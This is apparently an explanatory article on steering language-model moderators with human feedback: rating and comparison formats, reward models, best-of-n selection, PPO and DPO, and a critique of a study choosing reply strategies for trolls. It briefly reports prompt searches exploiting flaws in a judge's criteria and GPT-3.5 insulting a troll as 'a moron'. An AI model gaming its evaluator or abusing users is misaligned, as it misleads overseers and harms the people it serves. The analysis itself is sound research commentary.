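# Steering language models toward preferred moderation strategies with human feedback

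## How human judgements of outputs can change a moderating model's strategy

Online moderation means keeping a discussion within its rules or improving it. Automatic filters, volunteers and paid staff do most of it today, but researchers are also testing large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word and can therefore write replies to users' posts. One way to change how a model replies is to collect people's judgements of its outputs and adjust it so that the outputs they favour become more likely. This general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from comparisons between behaviours, instead of writing it as a numerical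 formula. There is no formula for a good moderating reply either, but many people can recognise one even if they could not have written it.

In a thread about a planned cycle lane, a resident posts, "Anyone who wants this lane has never done a day's real work. Go back to the city." A moderator could ask a question ("What would the lane change about your working day?"), give a warning ("Rule 2 bans personal attacks, and a second one means a day's suspension"), add context ("The current plan keeps the parking on the north side"), or stay silent and let other residents answer.

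None of the four removes the comment. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that computer scientists often use "moderation" to mean flagging and deleting content, while social scientists use "facilitation" to mean joining a conversation to improve it. Moderation in the wide sense includes both, and facilitation is the part that works by talking and removes nothing. The survey also describes how human moderators unofficially escalate from mild facilitation through threats to discipline. The warning is close to the limit of facilitation because it starts to rely on the power to suspend.

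The four options differ in strategy, which is the kind of move the moderator makes and is separate from wording. "Let's keep this civil, please" and "Rule 2 bans personal attacks" are both warnings, but a rater may like one and hate the other. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) similarly distinguishes the decision to intervene from the linguistic form of the turn that follows. The distinction matters for training because a model's wording can change a great deal (shorter, warmer, fewer clichés) while the model keeps making the same move in the same places.

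Language models seldom stay silent when moderating, although not intervening is also a strategy. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) trained ten specialists in computational social science on facilitation tactics, then showed them excerpts of six comments each and asked whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the ten usually said no. Six open language models, prompted with guidelines adapted from a survey, stepped in far more often. The ten were not working moderators, so professionals may not be equally cautious, but the wide gap suggests that human judgements might have to correct how often models intervene.

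### What a rating, a ranking and a critique record

A rating scores a single output on a scale. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to score replies from 1 to 7 based on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Ratings show how good each output is, so if every reply to the angry resident gets a 2, the developer learns that none of them is good. Ratings are worse at capturing small differences, because scores bunch up and, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) points out, people differ in what they take a 5 to mean. About 80% of the replies that Bansal and colleagues collected scored above 4, and human annotators gave many 7s.

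A ranking puts outputs in order, and a ranking of two outputs is a pairwise comparison. Rankings can distinguish between replies that a coarse scale gives the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two replies to the same prompt on a five-point scale and then say which was better. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference.

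A comparison shows which reply is better, but not whether either is good. "The warning beats the question" can be true of two excellent replies or two terrible ones, which is why Wang and colleagues added an option for declaring both invalid. A choice alone also doesn't show how much better the preferred reply is, so they asked for that too ("slightly better", "better", "much better"). Such graded answers are common in preference data, though *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) observes that current training methods largely ignore the grades. Comparisons also introduce distortions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* lists a preference for longer replies, a preference for a particular position in the pair, and circular preferences, where the question beats the warning, the warning beats the added context, and the context beats the question.

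Ratings and comparisons of the same replies can give very different results. Bansal and colleagues collected the two separately, turned the ratings into orderings (a 5 beats a 4), and found a mismatch in 58% of 500 human comparisons. The 58% includes every case where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, so it is not the rate of outright reversals. Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. Differences in procedure probably explain part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored and compared each pair as one task, and the team then averaged the most similar judgements and dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

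Written critiques can record the reasons for a judgement, such as "the threat comes too early", which scores and choices cannot. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked in a reply and to tick or write down why. This took 455 seconds per pair of replies, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice between the two, presumably because annotators spend most of their time reading carefully. However, annotators mark only what strikes them, so an unmarked sentence may be good or may just have gone unmentioned.

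When a rater prefers a short, polite warning to a rambling question, neither a rating nor a ranking shows whether the rater favours warnings, brevity or politeness. Two replies sampled from a model usually differ in several respects, and as CH-Wang and colleagues remark, one is rarely better in all of them. A team that wants to learn which strategy raters prefer has to separate strategy from wording. It could write several versions of each move, so that good and bad wording occurs on both sides, or ask raters directly which move they would make. It also has to offer silence as an option, because raters who only compare two pieces of text cannot vote for posting neither.

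### Changing the model's instructions

The method that needs the fewest resources is to change the model's prompt, the text containing its instructions, and leave the model itself alone. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) automates the rewriting. It starts with a pool of one or two prompts and a plain-language description of a good output. In each round it draws two prompts from the pool and generates outputs from both. A judge, who sees the outputs but not the prompts, picks the better set and explains the choice. A second model uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new prompt joins the pool. After 15 rounds, the procedure selects the best prompt.

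The judge in these experiments was a language model. Singhal and colleagues also describe an earlier method, POHF, in which people compare outputs and their choices are used to select a prompt from a ready-made pool. A moderation team could likewise use its own raters as judges.

The automated procedure ranked first on four of nine reasoning tasks, more than any rival optimiser, and scored 82.4% on a hard instruction-following test, against 84.5% for a leading competitor. The study did not test moderation, so these figures apply only to the search procedure. The advantage for moderators is that they can read the resulting instructions, and so can check, debate and edit one like "ask one question before you warn". However, language models are very sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording, and a prompt search can settle on instructions that exploit flaws in the judge's criteria, a problem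 related to over-optimisation in trained models.

Another approach gives the model a different instruction for each comment instead of using a single prompt for every thread. People first judge which strategy suits which comment, or compare replies whose strategies are known. A small classifier then learns to predict the preferred strategy from the comment and the discussion around it. When a new comment arrives, the classifier outputs a label such as "question", the system inserts "reply with a question" into the prompt, and the language model writes the reply. Because the classifier chooses the strategy and the language model chooses the wording, it is easy to tell which of them made an error.

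How well this works depends on the labels. Tsirmpas and colleagues trained classifiers on existing datasets to predict whether a human facilitator would speak next, and found them more reliable than prompted language models. The performance of both was still fairly limited. They attribute this to the training labels, which treat every comment by a professional facilitator as an intervention, so a bare "Thank you Joe" counts as much as a comment that gets a derailing argument back on track. The labels also record what facilitators did rather than what raters would have preferred them to do.

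### Turning comparisons into a score

The remaining routes mostly need a number for each possible reply, including replies no person has seen. The standard way to get one from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and long used for paired comparisons. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with $\Delta$ added for the gap between two rewards, it reads

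$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the angry comment and its thread), $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers the first. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good reply $y$ is in context $x$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If raters choose a warning over a question 73% of the time, the reward gap between them is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or almost exactly 1. If they choose the two equally often, the gap is 0. The formula uses only gaps, so adding 10 to every reward changes no predictions. The rewards, like the comparisons, therefore have no fixed zero point.

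A reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, that learns to output such numbers. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of collected comparisons, $y_w$ the reply that won, $y_l$ the reply that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set. The loss is small when winners score well above losers.

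A single comparison mainly shows which output is preferred, not how strongly, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, though common training methods pick up some of the strength implicitly. One way they do this is through frequency, because a preference that wins 73 times in 100 produces a smaller fitted gap than one that wins 99 times. This works only if the individual votes are kept. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that common practice reduces a 3-to-2 vote to one winner and then treats it like a 5-to-0 vote. If the 73% preference were handled this way, the warning would win nearly every recorded comparison, and the fitted gap would be far larger than 1. If the warning won every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would fit best.

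Ratings allow a more direct method than comparisons, in which a network learns to predict the score. Wang and colleagues compared ratings and comparisons on matched data, using a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. A model trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, the best one trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7%, and combining both sources gave 94.1%. With data of this quality, the choice of format hardly affected accuracy. Training on the annotators' written justifications did worse, at 88.1%. The benchmark covers chat, safety and reasoning, and a reward model could score well on it and still be poor at distinguishing a well-timed warning from a premature one.

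### Choosing the best of several candidates

A developer who has a reward model can use it to steer a language model without retraining it. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ replies to the same comment, the reward model scores each, and the system posts the one with the highest score. Bansal and colleagues used this method to test two kinds of feedback, rankings and ratings, and found that which worked better depended on how people judged the results. When people compared responses, selection with a reward model trained on rankings improved on the unaided model by 11.2 percentage points, and selection with one trained on ratings improved on it by 5.3. When people rated responses, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

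Selecting the highest-scoring draft changes a model's strategy surprisingly fast as the number of drafts grows. Suppose the model warns in 20% of its drafts and asks questions in the other 80%, and the reward model scores every warning above every question. The system then posts a warning if at least one of its $n$ drafts contains one, which has probability $1 - 0.8^n$. This is 59% for four drafts and 97% for sixteen. Only the order of the scores matters, so these probabilities would be the same if the reward model had correctly learned only a 51% preference for warnings.

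*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats selecting the best of $n$ outputs as sampling from a new model. A larger $n$ increases the reward but moves the new model further from the original. Researchers often estimate this drift as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, but the paper shows that the true value can be much smaller. In one of its examples, the drift never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that draws at random among the $n$ candidates, with higher-reward candidates more likely to be chosen. A temperature setting controls how strongly the selection favours high reward, and as it approaches zero the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

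### Retraining the model

Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ drafts for every reply posted. Retraining does the extra computation once, beforehand, and its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to imitate only the replies that raters scored highly, raising the probability of each successive word in those replies. If 60% of the approved replies to a given kind of comment are warnings, a model that imitates them well will warn about 60% of the time, whether raters approved the warnings for being warnings or for being short.

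Imitation can also achieve very little. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model with 8 billion parameters rewrite its own replies according to annotators' critiques, one disliked passage at a time. Four human judges then compared the trained versions, which were ranked by Elo score, a chess rating in which a higher score means more head-to-head wins. The original model scored 1383, and fine-tuning on the finished rewrites left it about the same, at 1377. Further training that made each rewrite more likely than the version it replaced raised the score to 1612, and also using every intermediate step raised it to 1634. A model trained on ordinary choices between two samples scored 1465.

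The judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the uncertainty is large. The model trained on ordinary choices could have trailed the best one by anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The task was answering questions about documents, so it is unclear whether critiques would help as much with moderation strategy. They may help less, because fixing one disliked passage at a time tends to soften or shorten a warning, while replacing the warning with a question, or with nothing, requires discarding the whole reply.

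Preference-based fine-tuning uses both the winners and the losers. The method that made it standard has two stages, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits it to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The developer first fits a reward model to comparisons, then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

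$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward of the trained model's current replies. The second term penalizes divergence from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

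The model writes a reply to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty from the score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the model's weights so that replies with high net scores become more likely. This process repeats many thousands of times. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on replies like the ones people judged.

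Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible model and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

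$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when the new model gives reply $y$ more probability than the reference model did, and negative when it gives less. Training raises the winning reply's probability relative to its starting value and lowers the losing reply's, with the largest adjustments on pairs the model currently orders wrongly. It uses only the stored comparisons, so it requires no sampling.

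Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later results have been more mixed, and several studies find DPO inferior to training with an explicit reward model. It is still widely used as a baseline, and many later methods are based on it. Huang and colleagues mention one of these, KTO, which doesn't need paired responses and so would suit a forum that has only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single replies.

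### How a 73% preference becomes a 93% habit

We can use the exact solution to calculate how preference-based fine-tuning changes a moderator's choice of strategy. In the earlier example, the model warns in 20% of cases and asks questions in 80%, and raters prefer the warning 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. To isolate the effect on strategy, we assume that every warning has reward 1 and every question reward 0, whatever the wording. After fine-tuning, the share of warnings is proportional to $0.2\times e^{1/\beta}$ and the share of questions to $0.8\times e^{0} = 0.8$.

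| Penalty $\beta$ | Weight on warnings | Weight on questions | Resulting share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 4,405 | 0.8 | 99.98% |

At $\beta = 1$ the model still asks questions more often than it warns, although nearly three quarters of the judgements favoured warning. At $\beta = 0.25$ it warns almost every time. The raters, their votes and the fit to those votes, as measured by the DPO loss, are the same in every row, because $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios is always 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The loss measures how well the model's changes account for the raters' choices, but the resulting share of warnings depends on $\beta$ and on where the model started. That share would equal 73% only at a $\beta$ of about 0.42, a value nobody would have reason to pick in advance.

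*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the same solution for any finite list of actions, so the arithmetic also applies to a menu of more than two moderation strategies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so under a weak penalty the model's variety collapses even when training works perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the first term of the objective, which maximises average reward; the penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51% majority, whose preference a model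 trained with no penalty would follow 100% of the time.

The starting model matters as much as the penalty. Xiao and colleagues show that at $\beta = 1$ the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so any imbalance in the reference model carries over. If raters like added context and questions equally, and the reference model asked eight questions for every note of context, the tuned model will keep that ratio at any $\beta$. If silence has a starting probability of 0.1% and a reward 1 higher than every other option, its probability rises to only 0.27% at $\beta = 1$ and about 5% at $\beta = 0.25$. An option with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. A model that intervenes as readily as those Tsirmpas and colleagues tested may therefore need more than preference training, such as supervised examples of staying out or a separate classifier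 that decides whether to speak.

Real training stops before it reaches the exact optimum, and real rewards vary with wording as well as strategy, so the percentages in the table are limits, not forecasts. Some training methods change these limits. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that in theory the model reproduces the proportions the reward model implies. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good outputs that the original model rarely produced, which evens out the probabilities of all good outputs.

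The right share of warnings may not be 73%. Xiao and colleagues think a model should preserve proportions because they carry information, such as how many of a restaurant chain's customers want a vegan dish. Rafailov and colleagues, however, point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, we don't want a model to assert it half the time. For a moderator, much depends on where the dissenting 27% comes from. If raters disagree about the same comment, a consistent answer has some advantage, since users will notice when identical insults earn a suspension threat one day and a friendly question the next. But the 27% may come from different comments, for which a question was better. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the comment, so it can in principle capture this if the comparisons cover enough kinds of comment for the reward model to learn which ones call for a question. Otherwise,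 it learns the average gap of 1 and applies it to every comment.

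## Choosing a reply strategy for trolls from human preferences

Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) wanted to know whether people prefer different reply strategies for different kinds of troll. For *Towards Effective Counter-Responses*, they collected people's preferences about replies to trolling, which means disrupting a community by provoking anger, offending people or derailing discussions.

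The researchers started from downvoted Reddit comments and used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to pick out the likely trolls. On 100 comments that the team labelled by hand, GPT-3.5 was right 74% of the time. Always answering "not a troll" would have been right 78% of the time, because 78 of the comments were not trolling. Annotators could skip comments that weren't trolling, which presumably removed many of the mistakes.

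GPT-3.5 then wrote seven replies to each comment, one for each of seven strategies that the linguist Claire Hardaker described. Six annotators saw the forum's name, the original post, the troll comment and the seven replies. They labelled the kind of trolling and picked the reply that best resonated with, changed or represented their own views. This produced 875 labelled samples, each with one preferred reply.

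| Strategy | What the reply does | Picks for overt trolling | Picks for covert trolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Treats the comment as sincere and answers it | 16 | 227 |
| Ignore | Continues the original discussion without acknowledging the comment | 7 | 117 |
| Expose | Corrects false or harmful claims | 55 | 111 |
| Challenge | Condemns the behaviour, often with emotion | 131 | 19 |
| Critique | Comments on how poor the trolling attempt is | 78 | 29 |
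| Mock | Makes fun of the comment | 22 | 20 |
| Reciprocate | Answers in kind, with hostility or sarcasm | 43 | 0 |
| Total | | 352 | 523 |

Lee and colleagues call the first three strategies nudging and the other four confrontational. Overt trolling includes open aggression, shocking provocation and harmful advice disguised as help. Covert trolling includes subtler provocation, nitpicking and digression. Annotators picked a confrontational reply for 78% of the overt trolling and a nudging reply for 87% of the covert trolling.

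Harmful advice doesn't fit the pattern. It counts as overt trolling, but annotators chose nudging replies for 26 of the 50 cases, and 24 of those were corrections. The annotators seem to have considered whether there was a false claim to correct as well as how hostile the troll was.

Some of the pattern may come from how the replies were generated. The definitions given to GPT-3.5 already match strategies to comments, with Challenge for offensive or threatening behaviour and Engage for misunderstandings and differing views. A Challenge reply to a harmless digression was therefore likely to read badly, and annotators may have rejected it for its clumsy writing rather than its strategy. GPT-3.5 also wrote only one reply per strategy, so if it was bad at jokes, the results would look the same as if people disliked mockery.

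The menu also had no option to post nothing, because even Ignore is a reply. That is a serious gap for trolling in particular, since trolls often count any attention as a success, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It also fails to address language models' eagerness to intervene, which Tsirmpas and colleagues consider bad enough to make the models unusable as autonomous facilitators.

### Earlier evidence that people prefer some strategies

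The hypothesis came from research on counterspeech, which means replying to hateful or abusive speech instead of deleting it. For *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023), Mun, Vianna and colleagues wrote six replies to each of ten stereotypes, each using a different strategy. They told crowd workers to imagine being content moderators and to choose the two most convincing replies. The most common first choice was "broadening", or pointing out that people in any group vary. The least common was general denouncing, or calling the statement hurtful or wrong without further argument. Preferences also depended on the stereotype, and workers never chose broadening against one about feminists.

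Mun and colleagues then checked which strategies GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, used without guidance. On one set of hateful posts, 96.9% of its replies contained general denouncing, compared with 48.3% of the replies in the dataset, which people and a model had written together. The exact gap is doubtful because GPT-4 also labelled the replies. When checked against the researchers' own labels, GPT-4 detected denouncing with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.46, barely above the 0.44 that a program would get by always answering "absent".

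Lee and colleagues cite *What makes good counterspeech?*, a 2023 comparison by Zheng, Ross and Magdy, which found that people do not universally prefer the gentle, guiding replies that language models tend to give.

### Predicting the strategy, then writing the reply

Lee and colleagues built a system in which a classifier picks the strategy and a language model writes the reply. The classifier is Flan-T5 Large, a small open language model, which they fine-tuned for about an hour on one graphics processor. It uses the post, the troll comment and the kind of trolling as input. GPT-3.5 then writes the reply from a prompt that contains the definitions, an example of the chosen strategy and an instruction to use that strategy.

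On 50 new comments, the predictor chose correctly between nudging and confrontation 82% of the time. It predicted the exact strategy, out of seven, 38% of the time on these comments and 26% of the time on a separate development set of about the same size.

The annotators' picks show how modest this result is. A program that knew only the kind of trolling and always chose the annotators' favourite strategy for it, such as Challenge for aggression and Engage for subtle provocation, would agree with 379 of the 875 picks, or 43%. The simpler rule "confront overt trolls, nudge covert ones" would get the broad category right 83% of the time. These figures are slightly inflated because the rules were set and tested on the same data, and 50 comments are too few for a precise comparison. Still, nothing suggests that the fine-tuned model learned more than a preferred strategy for each of the six kinds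 of trolling.

Using the table would also require a label for the kind of trolling. People supplied that label in the experiment, but a working system would have to get it from moderators or from another classifier, which would add its own errors.

### How five evaluators judged the replies

The team compared three versions of GPT-3.5 on the 50 comments. The unguided version received only the post, the comment and one example of the task. Another version received the kind of trolling and the definitions of all the strategies, and chose a strategy itself. The guided version used the strategy chosen by the predictor. Five evaluators ranked the three replies to each comment and scored each reply from 1 to 5 for constructiveness (keeping to the topic and encouraging others to join in) and supportiveness (defending the people the troll had targeted).

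| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Constructiveness | Supportiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1.82 | 4.03 | 3.94 |
| Chose its own strategy | 2.44 | 3.03 | 3.05 |
| Guided by the predictor | 1.74 | 4.25 | 4.07 |

The guided version beat the unguided one by 4.8 percentage points in head-to-head preference. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in about three out of ten experiments (p = 0.314). The evidence is stronger for the guided version's advantages in constructiveness (p = 0.014) and supportiveness (p = 0.041), though the second would not be significant after the usual correction for comparing three pairs of models. The tests treat the 250 judgements as independent, although they came from only five people and 50 comments.

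Oddly, a system built on preferences improved both ratings more clearly than it improved preference. The unguided model mostly nudged, and people may already have liked that well enough. The learned strategies could also backfire. In a thread about reparations for slavery, a commenter posted an obscene remark about racists. The guided model's reply returned the insult before making its argument, and evaluators rated it 3.2 for constructiveness. They gave 4.6 to the unguided model's reply, which went straight to the argument.

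Both versions beat the one that chose its own strategy in more than 70% of comparisons. When given the full list of strategies, GPT-3.5 became confrontational with most trolls and called one of them a moron. At least for this model, replies were worse when it knew the available strategies than when it knew nothing about them, and the predictor was useful mainly because it limited the model's choice.

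### Matching a mix of strategies or choosing the favourite

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each version reproduced the annotators' mix of strategies. Let $p$ be the share of human preferences in each combination of trolling type and reply strategy, and $q$ the corresponding shares for a model's replies. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares both with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}.$$

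KL divergence also appears in the penalty term of preference-based fine-tuning. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Using the broad categories (overt or covert, nudging or confrontational), the guided version scored 0.156, the unguided one 0.253 and the one that chose for itself 0.288. With all six kinds of trolling and all seven strategies, the distances were 0.338, 0.378 and 0.409 in the same order, so most of the guided version's advantage was in the broad categories. Fifty comments are also very few for 42 combinations, and even a perfect imitator would score above zero by chance.

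A model can closely match the annotators' mix of strategies and still pick the wrong one for individual comments. For digressions, annotators picked Ignore 40% of the time, Engage 37% and Expose 14%. A model could match this mix by choosing at random in those proportions, or it could maximise agreement with the annotators by always choosing Ignore. Across all six kinds of trolling, choosing at random in the annotators' proportions would reproduce the mix exactly but agree with only 29% of the individual picks. Always choosing the most popular strategy for each kind would raise agreement to 43%, but would also raise the distance from the annotators' mix to about 0.61.

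Lee and colleagues treat a small distance as a sign of alignment with human preferences, but their predictor outputs only the strategy with the highest predicted probability for each comment. It isn't designed to match a mix of strategies, and its output varies only because the comments differ.

The mix of replies people prefer also differs from the mix they write. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows that a model that starts from the distribution of human-written responses moves away from it when preferred responses get extra weight. In all four of the paper's experimental settings, this weighting improved the fit to preferences but reduced the coverage of human responses. A moderation team might accept that trade-off because, in Mun and colleagues' results, denouncing is common in the counterspeech people write, but few readers find it the most convincing.

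However, choosing the favourite strategy is not necessarily fair to a divided community. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that standard preference training assumes a single set of preferences, so when users differ it may not satisfy them even on average. Lee and colleagues' data cannot show how divided people are about a given troll, because each sample records only one pick. All six annotators worked through the same 40 samples in a training session, so their agreement could have been measured, but the paper doesn't report it.

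### Whose preferences these were, and what nobody observed

The team recruited six annotators aged 22 to 32, five of them men, through university advertisements. They knew Reddit but did not need moderation experience. The five evaluators were all men aged 22 to 27. Their approval is evidence of what some young Reddit users like to read, and professional moderators might choose differently. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared 863 registered users of an American publisher's comment section with its professional moderators. The users would have published about two thirds of a set of uncivil comments, and their decisions were closer to those of the publisher's AI system than to the professionals'.

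Lee and colleagues conclude that their approach "guides constructive discussion and reduces the negative effects of trolls", but nobody posted the replies in a discussion to test this. The evaluators only read each reply and estimated whether it would encourage people to join in. Participation can be measured, as Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) did in *@GrokSet*. They found that posts by the chatbot Grok on the social network X drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same threads. Grok mostly answers users' questions there, so the figure is weak evidence about replies to trolls, but it shows that a model's posts can be fluent and still draw fewer replies than people's posts.

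The team thought they had too little data for supervised or preference-based fine-tuning of the model that writes the replies. Each pick implies that one reply beat six others, so the dataset contains 5,250 comparisons, which are unusually suitable for fine-tuning because the candidates differ by design in strategy. But they cover only 875 samples, and with one wording per strategy, a model trained on them might learn GPT-3.5's stylistic quirks along with the annotators' preferences.

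### What later work adds

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its poor choices of strategy may be weak evidence about current models. The annotators' preferences are probably less outdated, although they also depend on how well GPT-3.5 carried out each strategy.

Some newer systems again let the model choose the strategy. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes an assistant for teenagers in which a prompted model picks one or more strategies from a list. Others fix the choice in advance. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) links each category of hate speech to a counter-strategy and uses a separate classifier to check whether the reply follows it. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) argue in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* that the most useful test of such a classifier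 is whether it ranks competing models correctly, which its accuracy measures less directly.

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the components of a strategy. Its chatbot used eight strategies, combining two sentence types (question or not), two tones (positive or negative) and two aims (appealing to reason or to emotion). The participants were community members who opposed hate speech but normally stayed silent, and each saw all eight strategies across different topics. Appeals to reason did relatively well, especially in a positive tone, and strategies were less effective when they didn't suit the context. Poor replies discouraged some bystanders from joining in but provoked others to step in themselves. Like Lee and colleagues' study, this one relied on what people reported after reading, but it asked about their willingness to take part as well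 as their opinion of the text.

### What Austrian internet users accept

The reply people prefer from a given set may still be less welcome than a response outside that set. *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* (Wiesner, 2026) tested a wider range of responses in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users. According to Barr's summary for the University of Vienna, participants were aged 18 to 69 and judged randomly assigned scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether a comment contained an insult or misinformation, whether the moderator was a person or an AI, whether the moderator explained the decision, and whether the response was deletion, a warning label, a reminder of the guidelines or counterspeech.

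Users generally favoured deletion for insults and more interactive responses, such as counterspeech, for misinformation. Lee and colleagues' annotators likewise preferred corrections when a troll gave harmful advice. But users' preference for deleting insults casts doubt on the annotators' preference for confrontation. The annotators could not delete an insult, so when they picked Challenge they may have been choosing the strongest response available. The 18 professional moderators interviewed for *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation* (Wiesner, Schäfer and Lecheler, 2025) make a similar distinction, tending to delete clear violations and reply in doubtful cases.

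The options offered may also explain an apparent conflict over misinformation. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, most of 2,564 respondents preferred suppressing harmful falsehoods to protecting free speech. They were deciding whether to remove posts and penalise accounts, and could not choose a corrective reply. The posts also concerned grave subjects, such as Holocaust denial and opposition to vaccines, and respondents saw the consequences of the misinformation.

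The Austrian participants accepted moderation more readily from people than from AI. Lee and colleagues' comparison could not detect this difference because a model wrote all three replies, so people may still object to the preferred reply when it comes from a machine. Acceptance in Austria also depended on political identity and attitudes to censorship. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, report a similar link across ten countries. A predictor trained on six annotators' choices could therefore mispredict preferences on a forum with different politics, even if it interpreted every troll's comment correctly.

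## When ratings and comparisons disagree about professional and generated replies

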